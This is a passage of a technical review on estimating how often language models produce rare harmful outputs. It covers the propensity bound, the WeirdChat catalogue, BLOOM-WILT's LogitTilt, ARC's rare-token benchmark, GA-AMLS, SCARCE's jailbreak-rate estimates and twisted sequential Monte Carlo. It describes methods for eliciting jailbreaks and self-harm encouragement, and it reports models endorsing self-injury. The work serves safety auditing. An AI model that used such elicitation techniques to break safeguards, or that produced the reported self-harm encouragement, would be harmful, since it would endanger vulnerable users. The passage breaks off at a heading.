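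The tests covered 3,600 common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts per item, the mixture elicited 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the aberrant behaviours from Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure for misconceptions to 93%. Fine-tuning alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later stages added only about four or five percentage points. The same Llama model judged the responses.

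These percentages are the shares of items for which at least one attempt succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 7.4% chance would be enough to reach 85% in 25 attempts.

### The propensity bound

If a behaviour is so rare that no sampled response shows it, every prompt gets the same reward and the investigator learns nothing. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, a June 2025 Transluce report by Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues, addressed this problem with the propensity bound (PRBO). According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language.

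The bound follows from importance sampling over responses. Let S(x, y) be the severity score of response y to prompt x, and let Z(x) be the average of exp(λS) over the target model's own responses. Sampling instead from a proposal q that shows the behaviour more readily gives

Z(x) = average over q of [exp(λS(x, y)) × p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

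log Z(x) ≥ average over q of [λS(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) defines the reward for a single sampled response as the expression in brackets. The first term rewards responses that show the behaviour, the second rewards responses that the unmodified target would plausibly write, and the third penalizes responses that the proposal is likely to write. A response that the proposal always writes, but the target writes only once in a billion attempts, loses 20.7 points.

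This gives a bound on a probability if failures score at most 0 and all other responses score at most −1. The other responses then add at most exp(−λ) to Z(x), so the failure probability for the prompt is at least exp(bound) − exp(−λ). At λ = 20, the correction exp(−λ) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The two sides of the inequality differ by the KL divergence from q to the ideal proposal. Suppose the target can give ten harmful answers to a prompt, each with probability 10⁻⁵. A proposal that always writes the same one gives a bound of 10⁻⁵, while a proposal that spreads evenly over all ten gives 10⁻⁴, the true value. Missing some harmful answers therefore makes the bound looser but not false. Chowdhury (2025) calls it a "variational lower bound", the statistical term for a bound that tightens as q approaches the ideal proposal.

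The bound also varies less than an importance-sampling estimate, because the logarithm compresses very large weights, but it can be very loose. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a hundred draws would estimate the bound to within about 0.5 on the log scale, but the bound itself would correspond to a value 270,000 times smaller than the true one. The bound can be just as loose for long responses, because small mismatches add up over the tokens.

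The bound provides a graded training signal long before any ordinary response fails. If two prompts have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, a hundred ordinary responses to each will almost certainly all be harmless. With a good proposal, the prompts' rewards still differ by about 6.9. But the investigator can also raise its reward by choosing prompts where the bound is tight, which steers the search towards failures that the proposal already generates well.

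Once the investigator finds effective prompts, the target's ordinary responses become informative too. A combined reward takes the larger of the rewards for one response drawn from q and one drawn from the target, then subtracts log 2. This is still a valid bound because half the larger of two positive numbers never exceeds their average.

Transluce used the bound to train investigators by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. As 3Blue1Brown reports, they found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case, Qwen-2.5 14B endorsed self-injury as a remedy for writer's block.

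### WeirdChat

Transluce's next project, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), collected such findings into a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and over 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers used two kinds of search. One evolves prompts towards a behaviour with access to the model's internals, and the other generates and tests many prompts using only the responses.

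The behaviours range from inventing a user's name to encouraging suicide. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma, and a model called Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning products.

The searches also exploited mistakes by the judge. An early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label the transcripts the searches found, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

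After grouping similar prompts, they sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. New responses are needed because the one that first drew attention to a prompt is not a fair sample. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses, while others appeared consistently.

Those rates apply only to the prompts the search selected. A pattern with a 1% rate contributes 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability if one message in a thousand fits it, but only 10⁻⁹ if one in ten million does. The catalogue has no reference distribution over prompts, so it doesn't show which case applies.

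### BLOOM-WILT

BLOOM-WILT adapts both the prompts and the responses. It extends Bloom, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios for a given behaviour, converses with the target and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10. Anthropic reports Bloom's results as an elicitation rate, the share of conversations in Bloom's own scenarios that score at least 7.

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, add two components. The first lets the auditor revise its strategy after seeing the scores of earlier conversations. The second, LogitTilt, changes how the target model's reply is sampled. It runs the target twice at each token, once normally and once with instructions to show the behaviour, and samples from

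q(token) ∝ p(token) × b(token)^β

where p is the normal distribution and b the instructed one. Here β is a strength that acts like an inverse temperature. Suppose the next token must begin either a refusal, with p = 0.98 and b = 0.1, or a harmful answer, with p = 0.02 and b = 0.9. At β = 1 the harmful answer's probability rises to 16%, and at β = 2 to 62%.

Skapars and Manino compared how well the components elicited encouragement of self-harm from Qwen3.5-4B, using 100 three-turn scenarios and equal computing time. Behaviour presence is the judge's average score as a percentage. Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unmodified target assigns to the tokens of its replies.

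| Method | Behaviour presence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, best of 8 samples | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Revised strategy only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Both (WILT) | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Across four small models and eight behaviours, WILT scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 cases. It also ranked the models differently. Bloom scored Qwen3.5-4B as over 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, but WILT scored the two as equally unsafe. Skapars and Manino consider WILT's ranking closer to the models' true worst case. Bloom's ranking may still be a better guide to how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

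The replies can still be rare despite their high token probabilities. Multiplying p by b favours tokens that were already likely, which raises the average token probability. Even at 40% per token, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the failure rate depends on the total probability of all failing replies.

Skapars and Manino checked how many ordinary samples would match one tilted reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. The scores were a poor guide to these numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching a tilted reply took 63 ordinary samples in one case and 898 in the other.

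The replies that ordinary sampling eventually found differed from LogitTilt's and were no more probable under LogitTilt than earlier ordinary replies. This suggests that LogitTilt would be a poor importance-sampling proposal, since a proposal should make the target's own failures more probable.

### Restoring the weights

Unlike PE-SMC's mixture, trained investigators write text directly. They also spread the computation needed for search across behaviours. Once Li and colleagues had trained their models, each new misconception took only 25 prompts. But none of these systems, as used, reweights its prompts to match a distribution of ordinary traffic, so their success rates do not estimate a failure probability.

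The missing importance weight is p(x)/g(x), where p is now the reference distribution. Multiplying each prompt's failure rate by this weight and averaging the results would estimate the overall failure probability. Adding log p(x) − log g(x) to the reward extends the propensity bound in the same way.

To calculate p(x), researchers need a reference distribution that assigns a probability to any prompt, which a log of past conversations does not do. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson et al., 2026) suggests using a language model that simulates users. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) instead searches for categories of queries that lead to failures. A developer could count how much real traffic falls into such a category, even if they couldn't calculate the probability of any single query in it.

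If an investigator writes the prompt x directly, its probability g(x) is easy to compute as the product of its token probabilities. For a mixture, g(x) is the average over the components. It is harder to compute for Li and colleagues' two-stage version, because many intermediate responses could lead to the same prompt. Researchers can instead weight each pair of prompt x and intermediate response y, with p(x)p(y|x) in the numerator and the product of the two models' probabilities in the denominator. They must also keep every prompt, since picking the best of 25 changes the distribution the prompts come from.

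LogitTilt already computes both probabilities needed to weight each reply. In the two-token example at β = 2, the harmful answer's weight is 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03. However, LogitTilt excludes tokens whose normal probability is below a floor, so no weight can recover failures that contain them. WILT also selects one of several conversations per scenario, and an unbiased estimate would have to avoid this selection.

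Even with exact weights, the investigator must match the event posterior closely. A KL divergence of 0.25 per token adds up to 12.5 over a 50-token prompt, the same total as in the earlier 100-dimensional example.

The investigator may also never write prompts that cause some kinds of failure. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of prompts, say 10%, from the reference distribution, which caps every weight at 10. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵ and half of it comes from prompts that the investigator never writes. Of 10,000 draws, 1,000 come from the reference distribution, and the chance that any of them finds one of the missing failures is 0.5%. Most runs would therefore report about half the true probability. It would take about 600,000 reference draws with no missing failures among them to show, with 95% confidence, that the total probability of such failures is below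 5 × 10⁻⁶.

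## Forcing a single rare token through inputs or activations

Researchers need rare events with known probabilities to check an estimator's accuracy. Wu and Hilton (2024) built such a test at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The failure event occurs when a small model's top next token is one particular token. They measured its true probability by brute force on billions of prompts, then tested how closely each method could estimate it using far fewer prompts.

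The target models are transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton defined eight reference distributions that draw each token independently, such as random English words, hexadecimal characters, or capital letters after "She screamed:". For each distribution and model, they ran 2³² (4.3 billion) prompts and chose as many as 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate, too few for brute force to find most of these tokens even once.

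### Two importance samplers

Both samplers favour prompts that raise the target token's logit, the number that a model gives each token before choosing the largest. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives every position in the prompt its own proposal:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ is the reference distribution for position i, and T is the temperature. The score sᵢ(x) is an average gradient that approximates how much the target logit would change if token x were at that position. The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so ITGIS updates them in turn. In each of 256 batches, it draws 256 prompts, updates a running average of the gradients and reweights the tokens. It then averages the importance-sampling estimates from all the batches.

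ITGIS can miss failures that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the model outputs the target token only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no token at either position makes that output more likely on its own.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole prompt. With M(x) as the target logit, its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T)

This is the annealed target from earlier, with f = exp(M) and λ = 1/T, but MHIS keeps the temperature fixed. It runs 32 random walks through prompts. Each step picks a position at random, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk's distribution converges to q. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreak prompts. MHIS discards the first 1,024 steps of each walk and keeps the next 2,048.

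The weights p(x)/q(x) require the normalising constant of q, which MHIS estimates from the same prompts. The estimated failure probability becomes

Σ exp(−M/T) over prompts that produce the token / Σ exp(−M/T) over all prompts

### One temperature for two tasks

In MHIS, the temperature T must be low enough for the walks to find the target token, but high enough for them to keep visiting ordinary prompts, which dominate the denominator. As a simple model of this conflict, suppose the target logit is normally distributed under the reference distribution, and the token wins when its logit is at least six standard deviations above the mean. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹. Lowering T shifts the mean of the sampled logits upwards. The last column uses Chatterjee and Diaconis's exp(KL) rule, and all the figures assume independent draws.

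| Shift of the mean (standard deviations) | Share of draws that produce the token | Expected hits in 65,536 draws | Draws needed for the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 88 | 90 |
| 6 | 50% | 32,768 | 66 million |

With a shift of 1, nearly every run returns zero. With a shift of 6, half the draws are hits, but the sample contains too few ordinary prompts and the estimate is typically tens of times too high. If every draw is a hit, the formula gives a probability of exactly 1. An annealed sampler avoids this trade-off because it builds up the normalising constant from the mean weights of its stages, so its last stage can be much colder.

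ITGIS has no such denominator because it can calculate q exactly. Instead, a low temperature concentrates its samples on a few tokens at each position, so it rarely samples other inputs that produce the target.

Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 for each method, model and distribution, and kept the one that worked best on 100 easier tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. In the simple model, a temperature that puts the mean halfway to the threshold for a 10⁻⁴ token would give only about one hit in 65,536 draws for a 10⁻⁹ token, so about a third of runs would find none. For hexadecimal prompts on the four-layer model, the best ITGIS temperature was 5, the highest they tried, which keeps the proposal closest to the reference distribution. The resulting estimates were little better than a constant guess, which suggests that the gradients barely helped.

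### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with activations instead of searching for prompts. It records the model's last activation vector on 65,536 ordinary prompts and whitens these vectors with a linear transformation that makes their coordinates uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. It then finds the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target token. QLD splits each recorded activation into a component along that vector and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. It estimates the token's probability as the share of these 4.3 billion synthetic activations that produce the token. QLD uses a sorting trick to avoid checking them one by one.

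The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. If they contribute equally, about p^(−1/2) recorded activations are enough, or 32,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, the number is p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one part contributes, QLD is no better than brute force.

QLD treats the two parts as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They conclude that the independence assumption limits its accuracy.

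### Scores after a correction

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's honest expectation minimises the expected loss. However, it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

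Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first passed them all through a fitted curve, ap̂^c + b, which turns every zero into b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss, leaving out the token being scored. These are the average losses, where "constant" is the best single guess for all tokens:

| Layers | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
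| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling beat QLD at every size, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. The largest gap was on prompts such as "A for American R for Return", which end with a letter and "for". On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on these prompts, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. ITGIS did better on Spanish text, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS.

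None of the methods is precise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or about four times too low.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the curve. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no prompt that produced the target, so their estimates were exactly zero. An estimate of zero could mean a true probability of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻²⁰ or zero.

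The ESS over all draws does not reveal the problem, because it measures how well the sample represents the reference distribution. A failure estimate requires good coverage of the event posterior, and a sample with no failures contains no information about that coverage. In the simple model with a shift of 1, the ESS is 37% of N, yet 98% of runs find no hit. With a shift of 3, the ESS is below 1% of N, but the estimate is usually within a factor of two of the truth.

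ARC notes that more advanced samplers might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. It did not try them because it was more interested in methods that need no failing input.

### GA-AMLS

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), raises a severity threshold in stages as RareTrap does, but its particles are activations. The severity score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the failure threshold is zero. Scoring a particle requires no prompt and runs only the end of the network.

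The method first records activations from 65,536 prompts and whitens them. It starts with 2,000 of these real activations as particles. At each level it keeps the top 40%, copies them to restore the population, and makes 900 attempted moves per particle. The moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm:

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

Here u is the whitened activation, h is the step size and ξ is random noise. π, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior, is a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The gradient therefore pulls particles towards typical activations, not towards the target token, and only the rising levels move them towards failure.

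A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, or 41 million attempted moves. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. According to the reported operation counts for the two-layer model, estimating 256 tokens with GA-AMLS takes about half as much arithmetic as the brute-force run that measured every token in the vocabulary at once. GA-AMLS should compare better on deeper models, because it runs only the last step while brute force has to run every layer.

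### A ranking that depends on the penalty

To score estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

They multiply it by p^(α−2), so that the same relative error costs nearly the same at every p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between errors in the two directions. At α = 1.5 the balance is even, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring ε, the costs are:

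| Error | Cost at α = 1.5 | Cost at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

These are the average losses on the benchmark:

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
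| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers, reversing Wu and Hilton's result. The missing correction for zeros explains much of the change. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its estimates. The importance samplers' losses depend heavily on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ but about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

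GA-AMLS does better than QLD at α = 1.5, although they nearly tie for two layers, and worse at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more from token to token, and some are far too low. At α = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low is penalised as much as 168 estimates that are 1,000 times too high.

Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing the method by how serious each error would be, and suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. But a cautious developer could also multiply every GA-AMLS estimate by a safety factor, and the comparison at α = 2 doesn't include that option. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS's best average is 17, the same as a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110.

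The true probabilities are also uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² prompts, so its measured probability has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size, even at α = 1.5. It still beat QLD on tokens with probabilities around 10⁻⁸, where the measured values are more reliable. For the most common targets, with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD was better on the two- and four-layer models.

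### Repeatable errors from the fitted prior

GA-AMLS estimates the failure probability under its fitted prior, not under the reference distribution. The prior treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, as in PE-SMC's mixture. The shape of the tails is largely an assumption.

Parulekar and Liu tested how much this matters on 12 hexadecimal-prompt targets with the two-layer model. None of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the heaviest tails they tried, compared with one at the default setting, six with lighter tails, and 11 with a normal distribution. Using a version of the Student-t distribution in which all coordinates tend to be extreme together removed the one bad estimate at the default setting. On two other prompt distributions, the choice made little difference.

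The usual checks did not detect these errors. The sampler accepted close to the intended 57% of moves, even in runs that ended far too low. In the runs examined, scores became nearly uncorrelated after 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 available. Five repeated runs for each of 264 targets agreed closely, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors on a log scale. As in the earlier two-peak example, agreement between runs did not indicate accuracy. The ESS is uninformative for the same reason as in RareTrap.

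### SCARCE

GA-AMLS can use logits as its severity score because its failure event is a single token. Most harmful behaviours have no such score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from examples. An encoder turns each input or response into a vector, called an embedding, and a function called a ruler measures how close the vector is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then raises a threshold on the ruler's output.

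The first test of SCARCE used images of handwritten digits and estimated how often small random changes cause a wrong label. The average true probability was 0.0040. The best rulers had a mean absolute error of about 0.00001, while a standard version of subset simulation gave an average estimate of 0.0096. However, SCARCE used about 670,000 queries per image, not far below the million used by the brute-force reference.

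The second test estimated how often users would jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attacking model rewrote harmful requests over 20 turns, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, judged the responses. SCARCE took its embeddings from the classifier's own activations. The best ruler was simply the position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. A threshold on this ruler does not coincide exactly with the judge's verdicts, so Wang and colleagues correct for the difference:

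P(jailbreak) = P(above threshold) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of above-threshold cases that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are above the threshold. The corrected estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

We can learn little about rare failures from this result. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues made the event rare by multiplying that rate by an assumed fraction of malicious users, such as one in 1,000. Brute force could measure a 10% success rate to within a tenth of its value in 900 conversations, and multiplying by the same fraction would give the same kind of estimate. The correction also needs labelled examples from the attack being measured. When Wang and colleagues reused the correction on another style of attack, the error was about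 42%, and new labels reduced it to 2.9%.

A small overlap between harmless cases and cases from attackers can inflate the estimate, as a judge's false alarms can. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the estimate doubles when harmless cases cross the threshold a thousandth as often as cases from attackers.

SCARCE has a guarantee that holds even if the run stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no more than 1/δ times the true probability of reaching the current level. At 95% confidence, the estimate can therefore be up to 20 times the true probability. The proof assumes that the estimate for each level is not too high on average. Wang and colleagues describe the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but the inequality implies a lower bound on the true probability, so it doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below it.

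### Activations without a matching prompt

GA-AMLS estimates how much of its fitted distribution produces the target token, but its particles are activations, not prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always lead to different activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt from its activations. However, most activations come from no prompt. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, so a particle drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of matching any prompt's activations.

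Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a similar result for steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They applied SipIt to steered activations from three models and found no matching prompts, and prompts assembled from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered behaviour. Mishra et al. warn against treating a successful intervention on activations as evidence that some prompt could have the same effect.

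A probability estimate does not require an exact match, however. A normal curve fitted to people's heights gives zero probability to any exact height, yet it can predict how many people are taller than two metres. Similarly, GA-AMLS needs the failure region to contain the same share of its fitted distribution as of real activations. The benchmark tests this directly, and the estimates for some tokens are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

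When the failure region may contain no prompt at all, the estimate may be an expectation over what the true probability could be, rather than a frequency. If the reference distribution is uniform over a million prompts, the true probability is either zero or at least 10⁻⁶. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ cannot be the true probability, but it can be a sensible expectation if there is one chance in a thousand that a single prompt fails. ARC's estimate for the hash function is an expectation of this kind, and a proper scoring rule rewards such estimates when it averages over many targets. A developer who wants to know whether one specific model can fail still needs a failing prompt or some other argument.

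Parulekar and Liu recommend checking activation-based estimates by searching for inputs. This check works only where the search is feasible, but Wu and Hilton are interested in activations mainly for cases where it isn't. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could train a model to lower the estimate itself, which would not require finding a prompt that makes the model fail. If the estimate relies on a fitted distribution, though, this training might exploit errors in the fit instead of making failures rarer.

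Another approach derives the distribution of activations from the network's weights instead of fitting it to samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for simple feedforward networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method is substantially more efficient than brute-force sampling, including for some rare events, but they have demonstrated it only on untrained networks.

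## Guiding partly written outputs with twists and splitting

A language model generates one token at a time, so a sampler can act before a response is finished. Each particle is a partial response, called a prefix, and the sampler can copy the prefixes that seem likely to end in failure and drop the others. The prompt stays fixed, and p is the probability that a response sampled from the target model for that prompt is a failure.

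In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train functions called twists to score prefixes and steer the choice of tokens. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the original model and decide only how many continuations each prefix receives.

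### A forecast for every prefix

A severity score usually applies to a whole response. A judge may find nothing wrong with the first ten tokens of an answer that ends badly, so the sampler needs a forecast. Let h be a prefix of t tokens. The twist ψₜ(h) is a positive number that estimates the chance that h will end in failure. It defines an intermediate target for each length:

πₜ(h) ∝ p(h) ψₜ(h)

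After the last token, the actual verdict replaces the twist. The verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the final target is the event posterior.

At each step the sampler draws the next token x from a proposal q, which turns the old prefix h into a longer prefix h′. The particle then receives the incremental weight

wₜ = [p(x | h)/q(x | h)] × [ψₜ(h′)/ψₜ₋₁(h)]

where ψ₀ = 1. The sampler resamples in proportion to these weights, and the product of the mean weights over all steps estimates p. Each twist appears once in a numerator and once in the next step's denominator, so the twists cancel. A bad twist therefore increases the random error but does not bias the estimate, provided that it is positive for every prefix that can lead to failure.

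### Constant weights from a perfect twist

A perfect twist equals the true chance that a prefix will end in failure. This chance is the average of the chances one token later, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the next token. For any given twist, Zhao and colleagues prove that the proposal with the least variable weights at each step is

q(x | h) ∝ p(x | h) ψₜ(h′)

Suppose a story's first word is "knife" with probability 0.2 and "cake" with probability 0.8. A story turns toxic with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵ after "knife" and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ after "cake", so p is 10⁻⁵.

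| First word | Probability under the model | Perfect twist | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 | 10⁻⁵ |
| cake | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ |

Both words have the same weight. If the later twists are also perfect, every later weight is 1, every particle ends in failure, and a single particle gives p exactly.

The weights are constant only if the proposal uses the twist. If the sampler draws the first word from the original model, the same perfect twist gives weights of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the ESS is 31% of N. Resampling then corrects the proportions of the two words but adds noise.

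No one has a perfect twist to start with. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, the ideal score is the failure probability, so computing it means solving the original estimation problem.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the perfect twist. For each prefix length, their contrastive method minimises the KL divergence from the prefixes of real failures to the twisted target πₜ. The network's parameters move in the direction

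(average of ∇log ψₜ over prefixes of failing responses) − (average of ∇log ψₜ over prefixes drawn from πₜ)

Training raises the twist on prefixes that failures begin with and lowers it on prefixes that are common under the current twist. In the story example, an untrained twist has the same value for both words, so 20% of the prefixes from πₜ begin with "knife", compared with 80% of the failures. Training therefore raises the twist for "knife" relative to the twist for "cake". The two averages are equal when the twist for "knife" is 16 times as large, which is the true ratio of the failure chances.

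A failing response of 100 tokens provides 100 training prefixes, one of each length. The chosen KL divergence heavily penalises a twist that is close to zero where failures occur. Zhao and colleagues hope this penalty will keep the sampler from dropping promising prefixes too early.

The training needs examples of failures. When failures are common enough, researchers can sample from the original model and keep the responses that fail. Otherwise they run the sampler with its current twists and weight the finished responses by the true verdict. If none of those responses fails, all the weights are zero and the network has no failing examples to learn from.

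### Toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories, a small model that writes simple stories, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". A response counted as a failure if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one failure.

To check the estimates, they computed lower and upper bounds on log p. The lower bound is the average logarithm of the sampler's estimate. For the upper bound, they placed one exact draw from the event posterior among the particles, kept a copy of it through every resampling, and averaged the logarithm of the estimate over such runs. If the two bounds nearly meet, the sampler's output is close to the true distribution of failures.

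This check can reveal a missing group of failures that the ESS does not. In the earlier example with two pockets of failures, the true probability was 10⁻⁷, but almost every run of 1,000 draws gave an estimate of 10⁻⁹ with a perfect ESS. An exact draw from the event posterior comes from the neglected pocket 99% of the time and raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴. The bounds then differ by a factor of nearly 100,000. But ordinary sampling needs about ten million responses to produce that exact draw, so the check mainly suits failures that brute force can already find.

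The story experiment used 4 to 2,048 particles per run. Importance sampling with the original model as its proposal generally found no toxic stories. When the sampler also resampled with learned twists, the bounds eventually met as the number of particles grew. With the twisted proposal, the bounds needed orders of magnitude fewer particles to meet, and resampling made no visible difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the token probabilities rather than from copying and dropping prefixes.

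Another experiment weighted each story by the classifier's probability of toxicity instead of applying a threshold. It compared four ways of training twists against two methods, DPG and PPO, that use reinforcement learning to train a proposal directly. The last column is calculated using Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) draws.

| Method | Training principle | KL from target to proposal | exp(KL) |
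|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Match the prefixes of failures | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| DPG | Match whole failing responses | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| PPO | Maximise the score, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| Soft Q-learning | Make each twist agree with the next token's twists | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| SIXO | Distinguish failures' prefixes from ordinary ones | 1.98 | 7.2 |
| FUDGE | Predict the final verdict from each prefix | 2.00 | 7.4 |

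PPO had the lowest divergence when Zhao and colleagues measured it in the opposite direction, at 0.98 compared with 1.11 for the contrastive method. That measure can stay low even when a proposal leaves out some kinds of toxic story, so it is less relevant to estimating p.

All six proposals would be good enough for this target. The differences were much larger in a task where the model had to write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. In that task, DPG had a KL divergence of 4.9, the contrastive method 8.9 and PPO 14.1, which correspond to roughly 130, 7,000 and 1.3 million draws. Exact examples are easy to get in this task, because any text the model writes can be cut in two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact examples are available, and contrastive learning when they are not.

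### Finding failures to train on

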